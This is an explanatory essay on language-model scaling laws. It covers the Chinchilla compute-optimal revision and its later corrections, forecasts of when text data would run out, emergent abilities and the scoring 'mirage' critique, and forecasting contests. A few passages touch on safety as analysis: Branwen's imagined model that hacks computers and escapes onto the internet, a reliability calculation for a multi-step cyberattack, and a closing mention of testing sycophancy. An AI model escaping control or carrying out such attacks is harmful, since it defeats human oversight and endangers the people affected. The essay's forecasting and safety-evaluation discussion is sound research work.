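### What counts as scaling

Both camps can find support in this record because they classify the later additions differently. A sceptic can point out that the systems of 2026 needed more than pretraining, since they also use reinforcement learning, long reasoning and tools such as code interpreters and proof checkers. A neural network that sends its work to a proof checker looks a lot like the hybrid that Marcus wanted. A supporter of scaling can reply that these additions are mostly general methods that improve with more computation, and that none of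 them required hand-written rules of grammar.

AlphaGo had been open to both interpretations years earlier. Sutton and Marcus agreed about how the program worked, but Sutton counted computer Go as a victory for search and learning over human knowledge. Marcus, in the Nautilus essay, counted AlphaGo as a hybrid, because searching a tree of possible moves is a symbolic technique from the 1950s.

The two sides disagree in substance only where their predictions differ. The version of the scaling hypothesis in which ever larger text predictors suffice on their own has not been confirmed, and developers stopped relying on it before anyone could test it fully. The evidence strongly supports a broader version, in which neural networks keep improving as developers spend more on general methods of learning and search. On the sceptics' side, the prediction that such networks would remain unable to reason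 or plan until somebody built in symbols or replaced the architecture has failed. The claim that important ideas were still missing in 2022 has not failed, although engineers found several of them within about three years without giving up the transformer. Yudkowsky also thought that important ideas were missing, but he expected them to bring advanced AI sooner, whereas Marcus took their absence as a reason to think it was still far off.

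## The 2022 compute-optimal revision and how forecasters read it

In March 2022 a team at DeepMind questioned the scaling laws themselves, whereas most of the sceptics had questioned what larger models would be able to do. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) concluded that developers had been using their compute inefficiently by training models much too large for the amount of text they learned from.

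### Three estimates of the best split

The team trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They used the results to estimate, in three ways, the best model size for a given compute budget.

In one method, the team trained each size of model for four lengths of time, then found which run had the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute.

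Another method fixed the compute budget in advance. For each of nine budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ operations, the team trained models of many sizes, giving the smaller ones more tokens so that every run used the same amount of compute. For each budget, loss plotted against model size forms a U-shaped curve, because a very small model cannot learn much and a very large one gets too little training. The lowest point on the curve is the best model size for that budget.

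For the remaining estimate, the team fitted a single formula to the final losses:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The loss formula in "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" adds together a floor of 1.69 nats per token, a term for limited model size and a term for limited training data. Rosenfeld and colleagues had already found a formula of the same form at MIT.

The three methods gave an optimal model size that grows as C^0.50, C^0.49 and C^0.46, where C is the compute budget, compared with C^0.73 in 2020. Parameters and training tokens should therefore grow in about equal proportion, and the best ratio is roughly 20 tokens per parameter.

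| Increase in compute | 2020 advice: parameters | 2020 advice: tokens | 2022 advice: parameters | 2022 advice: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.4 times | 1.9 times | 3.2 times | 3.2 times |
| 100 times | 29 times | 3.5 times | 10 times | 10 times |

The large models of the time were badly undertrained by this standard. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model of GPT-3's size should train on 3.7 trillion tokens, about 12 times the number used to train GPT-3. Putting the models' sizes into the formula shows where their remaining loss came from.

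| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Loss from limited size (nats) | Loss from limited data (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 0.08 | 0.16 |

Tripling the parameters from GPT-3 to Megatron-Turing NLG reduced loss by only about 0.02 nats, and training on slightly less data cancelled almost half of that gain. In *chinchilla's wild implications*, the blogger nostalgebraist concluded that data was now the active constraint on language models and that most recent landmark models were wastefully big. TYPE III AUDIO later recorded the post among the readings for an AI safety course.

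### Chinchilla against Gopher

DeepMind had already trained Gopher, so the team could test the advice against it. The three methods gave a best model size of 40 billion to 70 billion parameters for Gopher's compute budget. The team trained a 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, on more than four times as much text as Gopher, using about the same compute.

Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0 percent for Gopher and 43.9 percent for GPT-3. It did better than Gopher in 51 subjects and worse in four, including formal logic and college mathematics. On 62 tasks from the BIG-bench collection, it averaged 65.1 percent, compared with 54.4 percent for Gopher. In 2021, a group of 73 competitive forecasters predicted that the best MMLU score in June 2023 would be 63.4 percent, which Chinchilla exceeded 15 months before that date.

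The comparison is good evidence, but other differences may have contributed to the result. Chinchilla also used a better optimizer and stored its parameters at higher precision during training, and both changes helped in smaller tests. It trained on four times as much data, so it may also have seen more of the test material. A smaller experiment had fewer of these problems. For 10²¹ training operations, the optimal model size was about 4.7 billion parameters under the 2020 laws and about 2.8 billion under the new ones. The team trained both models, and the smaller one reached a lower loss.

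### Why the 2020 exponent was too high

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Training programs usually raise it during a short warm-up and then lower it gradually, and the loss improves as the learning rate falls. Kaplan's team had planned the same schedule of about 130 billion tokens for every model. When they evaluated a model after 10 billion tokens, its learning rate was still near its peak, so the model looked worse than one whose schedule ended at that point.

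This explanation was reasonable but turned out to be a small part of the answer. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) pointed to the 2020 team's parameter count, which left out the table that turns tokens into numbers. The table adds little to a large model's total, but it makes up half the total in a model with about 10 million other parameters. By Pearce and Song's formula, when the parameters outside the table grow 100-fold, from 1 million to 100 million, the total grows only about 21-fold. Ignoring the table therefore makes the best model size seem to rise faster than it does.

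Pearce and Song took Hoffmann's formula, excluded the embedding table from the parameter count and simulated models of the sizes Kaplan's team had used. The exponent relating optimal model size to compute came out at 0.74 to 0.78, close to the 0.73 that Kaplan's team reported in 2020. Pearce and Song also trained five tiny models and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they excluded the embedding table.

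Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) found a more complicated answer in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. They reproduced the 2020 method and then corrected it step by step, using more than 900 training runs.

| Method, on one of their two datasets | Exponent for best model size |
|---|---|
| The 2020 method, before its correction for batch size | 0.84 |
| Also count the computation in the network's last layer | 0.71 |
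| Also shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Also fit the fall in learning rate to the length of each run | 0.57 |
| Tune batch size and learning rate for each model, with no fall in learning rate | 0.50 |

The 2020 warm-up lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, longer than the best training run for some small models. Those models needed extra tokens to get past it. This handicap disappeared as budgets grew, so the best number of tokens seemed to rise slowly and the best model size quickly.

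Matching the learning rate decay to each run changed the exponent by only 0.03, although Hoffmann and colleagues had thought it essential. The last row of the table agrees with their law without any decay. Their law was right, but the decay explains little of why the earlier law differed from it.

Pearce and Song attribute much more of the error to how parameters were counted than Porian and colleagues do. The step-by-step experiments by Porian and colleagues are probably the better guide, since they used models of up to 901 million parameters. Pearce and Song's models had fewer than 5 million, most of them in the embedding table.

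### An error in the new law

The new law also had a mistake. Under its formula, the best split of a compute budget makes the model-size term slightly smaller than the data term, but for Chinchilla the data term is twice as large. The formula therefore implied that even Chinchilla was too big for its compute budget and that about 70 tokens per parameter would be best, while the other two methods gave about 20.

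Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found out why in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They did not have the original data, so they recovered 240 results from the positions and colours of the points on a published chart. The formula from Hoffmann's team fitted these results poorly. The team had averaged the errors instead of adding them, which made the fitting program stop too early. Rounding an exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 then distorted the data term by about 13 percent.

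The reported uncertainty was also far too small. Hoffmann and colleagues had given a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the growth of model size, a precision that would have required about 600,000 training runs. They probably had fewer than 500. The corrected formula is:

L(N, D) = 1.82 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2,085 / D^0.366

The corrected fit gives an exponent of 0.51 and a ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other methods. The correction therefore strengthened the main finding, but it weakens the most dramatic readings because it lowers the estimate of Gopher's loss from limited data from 0.25 nats to 0.13. That is still more than twice the loss from its limited size, so nostalgebraist was right that data was scarcer but overstated the gain from adding more. Epoch AI lists several other works that relied on the faulty constants, including estimates of how to balance training costs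 against running costs.

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the published model sizes were ambiguous, because sizes calculated from the models' published dimensions differed from the stated ones by up to 15.2 percent. The best ratio of training tokens to parameters stayed near 20 whichever sizes they used. When they deliberately multiplied every size by a constant, the ratio changed but stayed steady as compute grew. Adding a constant to every size made the ratio drift with compute, which is roughly the kind of error that leaving out the token embeddings had caused in 2020.

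*Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula that combines features of the 2020 and 2022 laws. On one set of training runs, this formula's error in predicting larger models was about a third of the Chinchilla formula's. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the ratio of 20 minimizes training loss for a fixed training budget. The ratio doesn't account for the cost of running the model, so a company that expects heavy use will often train a smaller model, which costs less to run, for much longer.

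### Did timelines get shorter?

Cleo Nardo wrote *How should DeepMind's Chinchilla revise our AI forecasts?* in September 2022 during a six-hour work trial for Epoch AI. It lists eight implications for AI forecasts, several of which point in opposite directions.

The obvious reading was that timelines should shorten, since developers could immediately build better models without new chips or ideas. Nardo calculated that Google had spent about $12 million on training PaLM and could have reached the same loss for about $3 million. With the corrected constants, the same calculation gives a reduction in compute of about half instead of three quarters. The compute used in the largest training runs was growing four- to fivefold a year, so halving the compute needed equalled about six months of growth, and developers could make this reduction only once.

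A less obvious effect of the revision was that a company could run more copies of a model. The compute used to train Chinchilla could generate about 4.2 trillion tokens with it, nearly five times the figure for GPT-3, partly because each token takes less compute to generate. This gave people more reason to worry about many copies of an advanced system running at once.

Nardo also argued that the new law left more room for better algorithms, because it made data the bottleneck, and people show that language can be learned from far less text than models use. Nardo compared this to learning that a marathon runner with a good halfway time had run with untied shoelaces. A commenter objected that everyone knows how to tie shoelaces, whereas nobody knew how to make language models learn as efficiently as people, and research on such problems can stall for a long time. The objection seems right about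 timing, because knowing that a large improvement is possible does little to help predict when someone will find it.

### A brain-sized model needs more data

Cotra's biological anchors report had assumed that the data a model needs grows as N^0.8, where N is the number of parameters, but Hoffmann's result implies that it grows roughly as N. Cotra's brain-sized model had about 1,700 times as many parameters as GPT-3. If the two rules agree at GPT-3's size, the new rule requires 1,700^0.2, or about 4.4, times as much data and compute for the brain-sized model as the old one. Applying the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter directly gives about 9 times as much.

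The simplified medium-horizon calculation had training becoming affordable in 2044, and these factors delay that date by about five and seven years, respectively. The full report's forecast changes less because Cotra had already given some weight to exponents of 1 or more.

The revision means developers can reach any given loss with less compute, yet it pushes Cotra's forecast of transformative AI later because she fixed the size of the model by comparison with the brain. A forecaster who instead fixes the loss that a transformative model must reach should move the date earlier.

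Some readers argued for the second approach on the grounds that an animal would have to live twice as long to double its training data. Brains may therefore have evolved to be larger than they would need to be with unlimited experience, and a much smaller network with much more data might match them. Others replied that a larger network learns more from each new example, and that general intelligence requires fast learning.

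Evidence from later models supports the first group, at least for practical abilities. At 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of 10²⁶ operations produces a model with about 900 billion parameters, more than 300 times fewer than Cotra's figure. Most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less compute than this. They can do useful long tasks, which they should not be able to do if Cotra's figure were the minimum for such tasks.

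Nardo pointed out that a forecaster could also compare a model's training data with a person's. The post's figure for a lifetime of language was wrong by a factor of several hundred. It assumed 100,000 words a day for 50 years at two tokens a word, which comes to about 3.7 billion tokens. GPT-3 had trained on about 80 times as many without becoming transformative, so this comparison cannot be used as a forecast. Extending the same daily intake over two million years of human evolution gives 146 trillion tokens, but this assumes that evolution worked like training on text.

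### How much to trust the laws

The commenter jacob_cannell thought the main lesson was that scaling laws were less general and less useful than people had believed. Nardo described how following a mistaken scaling law can keep people from finding the mistake. Developers who believed the 2020 advice had little reason to train on more than 300 billion tokens, so they did not discover that more data would have helped.

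This criticism applies to some uses of the laws more than others. The 2020 curve for compute had predicted GPT-3's loss to within about 2 percent, so it hardly affects someone who used the curves to estimate the next model's loss. The team's advice on splitting a compute budget failed because it extended a trend from models so small that the token table and the warm-up distorted it. Cotra's use was riskier, since she needed the data requirement of a model far larger than any yet trained. Hoffmann and colleagues were also cautious about their own extrapolation. They had only two comparable large models, and their estimates of the best size bent downward at high compute, which suggested that even the new advice might favour models that were too large.

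### When would the text run out?

Nardo was most confident that developers would use up the available text sooner. In 45 language models published since 2018, parameters had grown about 3.0-fold a year and training tokens 2.3-fold, a balance between what the old and new advice recommended. If developers followed the new advice from April 2022, tokens would grow 2.8-fold a year.

Nardo combined these rates with nostalgebraist's estimate that all public text came to 3.2 trillion tokens. Training sets would reach that limit in May 2025 on the old trend and in December 2023 on the new one. After that, extra compute could only go into larger models. Under the corrected formula, even an infinitely large model trained on 3.2 trillion tokens would still have about a third of Chinchilla's loss above the floor.

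The limit was much too low. Meta used 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3 in 2024, according to the 2024 version of *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022). In November 2022, some of the same researchers had made a similar forecast in *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022), projecting that developers would exhaust high-quality text before 2026 and low-quality text between 2030 and 2050.

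For the 2024 version, they estimated that Google's index held about 250 billion pages, with an average of 7,000 bytes of text each. At about four bytes per token, this was roughly 510 trillion tokens, with a range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They judged that developers could use 10 to 40 percent of the text without much loss of quality, and that training on it several times would be equivalent to having up to five times as much data. They therefore put the effective stock at about 400 trillion tokens.

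Training sets were growing about 2.4-fold a year, a rate that would exhaust that stock between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028. Training a model on all of it at the Chinchilla ratio would take about 5 × 10²⁸ operations, roughly 100 times as many as Grok-3. If developers trained smaller models at five times that ratio, the stock would run out a year earlier. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model was trained at about ten times the ratio.

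The forecast had moved partly because developers, as Fortune (2024) reported, were making better use of their data and sometimes training on it repeatedly. Researchers had also found that carefully filtered web pages could work better than curated collections, so the old category of high-quality text was too narrow.

Nardo had expected the data shortage to favour companies with private data, such as Facebook and Google, and had hoped that coordination on AI would be easier among so few companies. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that adding private posts and messages would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half, because demand was growing so fast. Using those posts and messages would also violate people's privacy on a huge scale.

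### What has eased the shortage

Repeating data postpones a shortage but does not prevent it, because the benefit shrinks with each pass. Villalobos and colleagues cite experiments by Niklas Muennighoff and others in which repetition could make up for losing as much as three quarters of the text.

Synthetic data, which models generate themselves, has no such obvious limit. OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day by 2024. But a model trained repeatedly on its own output can start to produce less varied and less realistic text. Mixing in human text reduces the problem. Synthetic data worked best in mathematics, programming and games, where a program can check the answers and discard the bad ones.

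Reinforcement learning, one source of OpenAI's progress after GPT-4, takes this further because it requires problems and a way to mark the answers instead of more human text. Nardo had predicted that AI would improve faster at tasks with unlimited data, such as elementary mathematics, than at high-school biology. The later strength of models in mathematics and code fits that prediction.

Nardo drew a worrying conclusion for safety from the same idea. Far more has been written about making AI more capable than about alignment, so models might learn to do capabilities research sooner than alignment research. Reinforcement learning makes the size of the literature less important, but the gap between the two skills may remain because a program can measure whether a new training method lowers the loss, while there is no equally simple test of whether a model is aligned.

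Villalobos and colleagues expected only modest gains from better data selection, but in Patel and Han's small models, better data helped as much as using 12 times the compute.

The early forecasts of a text shortage were therefore wrong if read as predictions that progress would halt. The loss of OpenAI's models fell faster in 2026, when high-quality text was supposed to have already run out, than in the previous four years. The 2024 forecast is harder to judge because the range of years it gave had only just begun and leading companies rarely disclose how much text they use.

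## Emergent abilities and the gap between loss and capability

A scaling law predicts a larger model's loss, but most people want to know what the model will be able to do. Lukas Finnveden's *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020) was an early and careful attempt to predict capabilities from loss.

### Projecting test scores from loss

Finnveden took the published scores of the eight GPT-3 models in 11 test categories, such as translation, reading comprehension and arithmetic. To make the categories comparable, Finnveden rescaled each one so that guessing scores 0 percent and the best achievable score becomes 100 percent. For example, on a four-option test with a best achievable score of 95 percent, a raw score of 60 percent becomes 50 percent, because 60 is halfway between 25, the score from guessing, and 95.

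Finnveden then plotted the scores against each model's loss rather than its size. All eight models had trained on 300 billion tokens, which by the 2020 laws was far more than the small ones needed. This made the small models unusually good for their size, so a plot against size would have understated the benefit of scaling. Using loss avoids the problem if models with the same loss do about equally well on the tests, however they reached that loss. Finnveden extended the trends with straight lines and S-curves, and used the laws of Kaplan and colleagues to estimate the compute needed for each loss.

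Most categories improved at surprisingly similar rates, and GPT-3 scored about as well as the smaller models suggested it would. Near-perfect scores seemed to require at least 1,000 times more compute, which would have cost about $1 billion in 2020. Finnveden thought a model would more likely than not reach them with 100,000 to 1 million times more compute, which would cost $100 billion to $1 trillion. Better algorithms and cheaper hardware might reduce that to between $1 billion and $10 billion within five to ten years. Finnveden expected that such a model could automate customer service and routine assistant work, but probably not most of the economy.

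Arithmetic and unscrambling words did not fit the pattern. Small models made no progress on them, while larger ones improved very fast. Arithmetic had also distorted OpenAI's chart of average accuracy, because it supplied 10 of the tests while a typical category supplied four or five. When Finnveden gave every category equal weight, the average accelerated much less. Finnveden suspected that arithmetic and unscrambling were narrow tasks that become easy once a model learns the trick, and concluded that scale alone was unlikely to bring big surprises across a wide range of tasks.

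The method predicted average scores better than scores on individual tests. In *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”*, Finnveden found that the average score of Google's PaLM (April 2022) was right on the old trend. PaLM was above the curve for SuperGLUE but below the curves for question answering and the Winograd puzzles, which test whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to. Finnveden did not read much into the average, because the weighting was arbitrary and two years of better methods should have put PaLM above the trend. GPT-4's average was also on trend in 2023, but it covered only the four tests with published scores, and GPT-4 was off the trend on three of them.

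### Abilities that appear suddenly

Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic worried about performance on individual tests. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, they compared loss to a seasonal average and performance on a specific task to the daily weather, which varies much more. Any one task is a tiny part of what a model predicts, so performance on it can change quickly while the overall loss falls smoothly.

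Their clearest example is three-digit addition. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1 percent of the sums right, the 13-billion-parameter model got 8 percent, and the full model got 80 percent. In another example, doubling a Google model's size raised the share of its programs that solved the problem from 6 to 13 percent, after the previous hundredfold increase had hardly changed it. They also cited Gopher's scores on the MMLU exam questions, where guessing gives 25 percent. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30 percent, and the 280-billion-parameter version scored 60 percent. Those sizes differ nearly 50-fold, so the comparison is weak evidence that the rise was sudden.

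People may also overlook an ability because nobody has tried the right input, and scaling curves don't help predict abilities that nobody has thought to measure. The makers of the game AI Dungeon had adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, but players found that they could get it to discuss any topic.

Four months later, Jason Wei and colleagues defined an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. Performance stays close to chance up to some scale and then rises well above chance. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* lists many examples, including these (LaMDA is a Google dialogue model).

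| Ability | Smallest model that showed it | Training operations |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-digit addition, after training to write out the working | LaMDA, 40 million parameters | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Three-digit addition | GPT-3, 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Better answers to mathematics problems from reasoning step by step | LaMDA, 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Four- and five-digit addition | GPT-3, 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
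| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM, 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

The word-meaning test shows that a model's failure can be hard to interpret. When GPT-3 did no better than chance, OpenAI's researchers suggested that its design or training objective might be the cause, and proposed training a model that reads text in both directions. PaLM later scored above chance without any such change.

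However, the threshold for a task can differ between models. LaMDA needed about five times as much compute as GPT-3 to learn three-digit addition. On 14 other tasks, a 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM beat chance while LaMDA and GPT-3, both more than twice its size, did not. Wei and colleagues thought better data or design might explain this, but nobody had tested each difference separately because the experiments would have cost too much.

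Training methods can also fail below a certain model size. In one study, training models to follow written instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks, and helped only much larger models. Another group soon got the method to work on an 11-billion-parameter model with a different design. A safety researcher who tested a method only on small models could therefore reject one that would work on large models.

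### All-or-nothing scoring

Wei and colleagues noticed that on six of the tasks where performance jumped suddenly, small models assigned steadily higher probability to the correct answers as they grew, even while their scores stayed near chance. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo at Stanford developed this observation into a general explanation. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* argued that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers.

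Suppose that a model's loss on each token of the answer falls smoothly with size. The probability of getting one token right is then

p = e^(−loss)

If a test gives credit only when all L tokens are right, and each token is independently right with probability p, the score is about p^L. The table applies this to a five-token answer.

| Accuracy per token | Loss per token (nats) | Wrong tokens, on average | Exact matches |
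|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 2.5 | 3% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 1 | 33% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 77% |

The number of wrong tokens would fall from the start, but the exact-match score would barely improve until the model got most tokens right, and then it would rise rapidly. The Stanford team acknowledged that errors are not really independent, but treating them as independent reproduces the shape of the published curves.

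Multiple-choice tests have a similar problem. On a question with two options, a model that gives the correct one a probability of 0.45 gets no credit, while a model that gives it 0.55 gets full credit. The Brier score, the squared error in the probability, would improve only from 0.30 to 0.20. Short tests add to the problem because a model that answers one question in a thousand correctly will score zero on about 90% of 100-question tests.

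Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on four sizes of GPT-3, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted the corrections each answer needed, the jumps became gradual improvements, and with more test questions even the smallest model beat chance. In BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, more than 92 percent of the abilities that Wei had labelled emergent appeared under one of two scoring rules, exact match or multiple choice. LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score. The team also created a jump in image classifiers by giving credit only when a network got every image in a set right.

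The same reasoning makes GPT-3's leap on three-digit sums look much less mysterious. If each answer consisted of three independent digits, the reported scores would correspond to an accuracy per digit of at most 22 percent below 6 billion parameters, 43 percent at 13 billion and 93 percent at 175 billion. Accuracy per digit would still rise steeply, but it would start above zero.

The two largest models in the arithmetic experiments differed 26-fold in size, so a jump between them could have gone unseen. The team also suggested that some apparent jumps might be flukes, because there were so many combinations of task, scoring rule and model family. They estimated roughly a million combinations, but their own figures imply about 88,000.

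The paper claims that some reported emergent abilities are mirages, but explicitly leaves open whether language models can have real ones. Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* went further, suggesting that people could perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable abilities.

In Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, Tianshi Li of Northeastern University objected that the explanation does not predict which scores will jump, or when. Alex Tamkin of Anthropic thought some jumps remained even on one-step tasks and with continuous scoring. Wei replied that in arithmetic the right answer is all that matters.

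Wei's reply seems especially important for safety, because many dangerous tasks also require every step to work. If a cyberattack has 50 steps and any error ruins it, a model that is 90 percent reliable at each step would succeed about 0.5 percent of the time, while one that is 99 percent reliable would succeed 61 percent of the time. Models that can notice and correct their mistakes would need less reliability per step. The Stanford analysis helps evaluators here because measuring each step could warn them long before the whole attack works, although the attack would still become practical just as quickly.

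### Predicting scores since 2023

Like Finnveden, many forecasters now predict loss from compute and then test scores from loss. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) accepts that some emergent jumps may be products of scoring and that others may be real changes that happen at a particular loss. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a method for predicting loss on one dataset from loss on another, for training runs with up to about 20 times as much compute.

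The most encouraging result comes from *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), in which models of every size, trained with several ways of stretching limited data, fall on a single curve of task performance against loss. Small models got almost no answers right on the tests of mathematics, trivia and programming, so for those tests the researchers measured the probability each model gave the correct answer instead of whether it produced that answer. This is a sensible way to get a signal from small models, but it leaves out the step from probability to success, where many of the surprises occur.

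Other results are less regular. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) found that larger models trained on chemical data had lower loss, but their performance on specific tasks varied widely. It recommends running a small test of the actual task during training. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the best performance that models can attain instead of the average trend. According to *Small-Scale Experiments*, careful scoring removes only some of the irregularity. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still describes predicting task scores reliably as a challenge.

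### Would there be any warning?

The dispute matters for safety because it affects how much warning people will get. If abilities improve steadily, weak forms of a dangerous behaviour should appear first, and researchers can practise on those. If an ability can appear between one model and the next, or a safeguard can suddenly stop working, tests on today's model offer little reassurance about its successor.

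Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano argued about this in late 2021. Christiano expected progress to follow measurable trends fairly closely, up to and including very powerful AI. Yudkowsky expected the most important events to break from trend. Readers joined in, and much of the discussion turned to whether GPT-3 had been a surprise.

One commenter posted a chart of language models' losses on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text. GPT-3 was only a year or two of ordinary progress ahead of the trend, and the commenter did not find this very shocking. Branwen replied that this was a precise answer to the wrong question. He argued that no one could have predicted from the losses alone that a model would be useful at 0.80 bits per character, largely useless at 0.90 and a laughable toy at 0.95.

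Branwen illustrated the point with an imaginary interview in which a forecaster can extend the loss curve as far as anyone likes, but doesn't know at what loss a model could hack into computers and escape onto the internet, which ability will emerge next, or how much money another small drop in loss would earn. Branwen suspected that the overall curve was smooth only because it averaged hundreds or thousands of separate plateaus and breakthroughs.

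Christiano replied that people usually extrapolate performance on tasks they care about, and offered to predict benchmarks, revenue or the jobs AI would do. He doubted Yudkowsky could predict any of these better. Yudkowsky sided with Branwen. He thought a smooth trend could continue even as the world ended, and that the important milestones were hard to define beforehand. The commenter found it suspicious that all the continuous changes were easy to measure and none of the discontinuous ones were, and challenged Yudkowsky to name a jump and bet on it.

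Branwen overstated one part of the case. His imaginary forecaster cannot say when models will solve Winograd puzzles, but Finnveden had published a projection about a year earlier. His point about dangerous abilities was much stronger, because nobody had past scores for a model's ability to escape onto the internet, so there was no trend to extrapolate. Yudkowsky made a similar complaint about OpenAI's loss chart five years later. Christiano's side also complained, fairly, that a theory is almost impossible to test if it predicts surprises without specifying any.

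### More is different

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, discussed the problem in early 2022 in a series of essays called *More Is Different for AI*, named after a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson. In *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, he used "emergence" to mean any qualitative change that comes from an increase in quantity, and "phase transition" to mean a sharp one. Wei and colleagues later adapted their definition of emergence from his.

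He gave four main examples. Cheap storage made it practical for machines to learn from data, and cheap computation did the same for deep neural networks. GPT-2 and GPT-3 could perform tasks from instructions or a few examples without explicit training to do so. The last example was "grokking", which researchers had observed in small networks trained on artificial mathematics problems. After 1,000 training steps, a network had memorized its training examples but failed on nearly all new ones. At around 100,000 steps it suddenly began to improve on the new examples, and by a million it got almost all of them right.

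Steinhardt concluded that extrapolating trends undermines itself as a way to predict AI, because one trend is that other trends are breaking more often. He dated the four changes to about 1995, 2015, 2020 and 2021. Four dates are thin evidence of such a trend, and he admitted that his choice of examples probably favoured recent ones. The list also mixes methods that became practical (the first two) with abilities that appeared in particular networks (the last two).

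Steinhardt wanted researchers to combine trends with what he called the Philosophy approach, which relies more on thought experiments about future systems. He estimated that most machine learning researchers gave data 95 percent of the weight and philosophy 5 percent. He recommended a more even split, though his own was 70 to 30 in favour of data. One reader objected that all his evidence for phase transitions came from engineering and asked whether philosophy had ever predicted better. Steinhardt said he had not meant that either approach was superior, but he gave no example of a successful philosophical forecast.

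### A forecasting contest

Steinhardt was already testing how well people could forecast AI progress. In August 2021 his research group paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best scores on four benchmarks each June from 2022 to 2025. The table gives their predictions for June 2022 and the actual scores.

| Benchmark | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, problems from mathematics competitions | 12.7% | 50.3% |
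| MMLU, exam questions | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2, recognizing actions in video | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, recognizing images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU both fell outside the forecasters' 90 percent ranges. The best MATH score had been 6.9 percent when the contest began. Forecasters had expected it to pass 50 percent only in 2025, and Steinhardt had found even that surprisingly fast.

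The contest had some flaws. The average payout was only about $80 per benchmark, and the website limited how much uncertainty people could express. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a MATH forecast from an experienced team who didn't have that limit. The team gave only about a one-in-four chance that the best score would exceed 50 percent by 2026.

The MATH result depended on more than scale. The record-setting model, Minerva, was a version of PaLM that Google had trained further on about 26 billion tokens of mathematical text, and it reasoned step by step. MATH's creators had found that scores rose very slowly with model size and predicted that substantial progress would require better algorithms. They were largely right about the need for better algorithms, but progress came much sooner than people expected. The scoring may also have magnified the gain. If a typical problem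 took ten steps and every step had to be right, raising the score from 6.9 to 50.3 percent would require raising reliability per step only from 77 to 93 percent.

Steinhardt made his own forecasts for the following year and did much better. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* reports that the June 2023 MATH score, 69.6 percent, was at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU score was at the 66th. For MATH, he had considered overall trends and listed specific possible improvements, such as larger models and more training on mathematics. The public forecasting site Metaculus did about as well, while Hypermind's forecasters again greatly underestimated MMLU. In a separate 2022 tournament, generalist forecasters with strong records initially put the 95th percentile for the best MATH score in 2024 at 55 percent, a mark the actual score passed a year early.

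Two successful forecasts are a small sample, and both were for established tests only a year ahead. They suggest that people who follow the methods closely can sometimes predict scores that a loss curve would not reveal, but they are less helpful for abilities that nobody has built a test for yet.

Steinhardt was more troubled by the first year's result on altered images, the only benchmark where progress fell short of the forecast. He worried that abilities were improving quickly while safety properties lagged. One image test is weak evidence for such a broad pattern, but the result was a reason to measure safety properties directly instead of assuming they would improve along with abilities.

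## Whether truthfulness, sycophancy and harmlessness improve with model size

By the time Steinhardt worried that safety was lagging behind ability, other researchers had begun to test safety properties in models of several sizes and plot the results, as Kaplan and colleagues had done for loss. If such a plot shows that a fault is mild in the largest available model but worse than in smaller ones, researchers have reason to expect it to worsen in larger models and can look for a remedy before it becomes severe.

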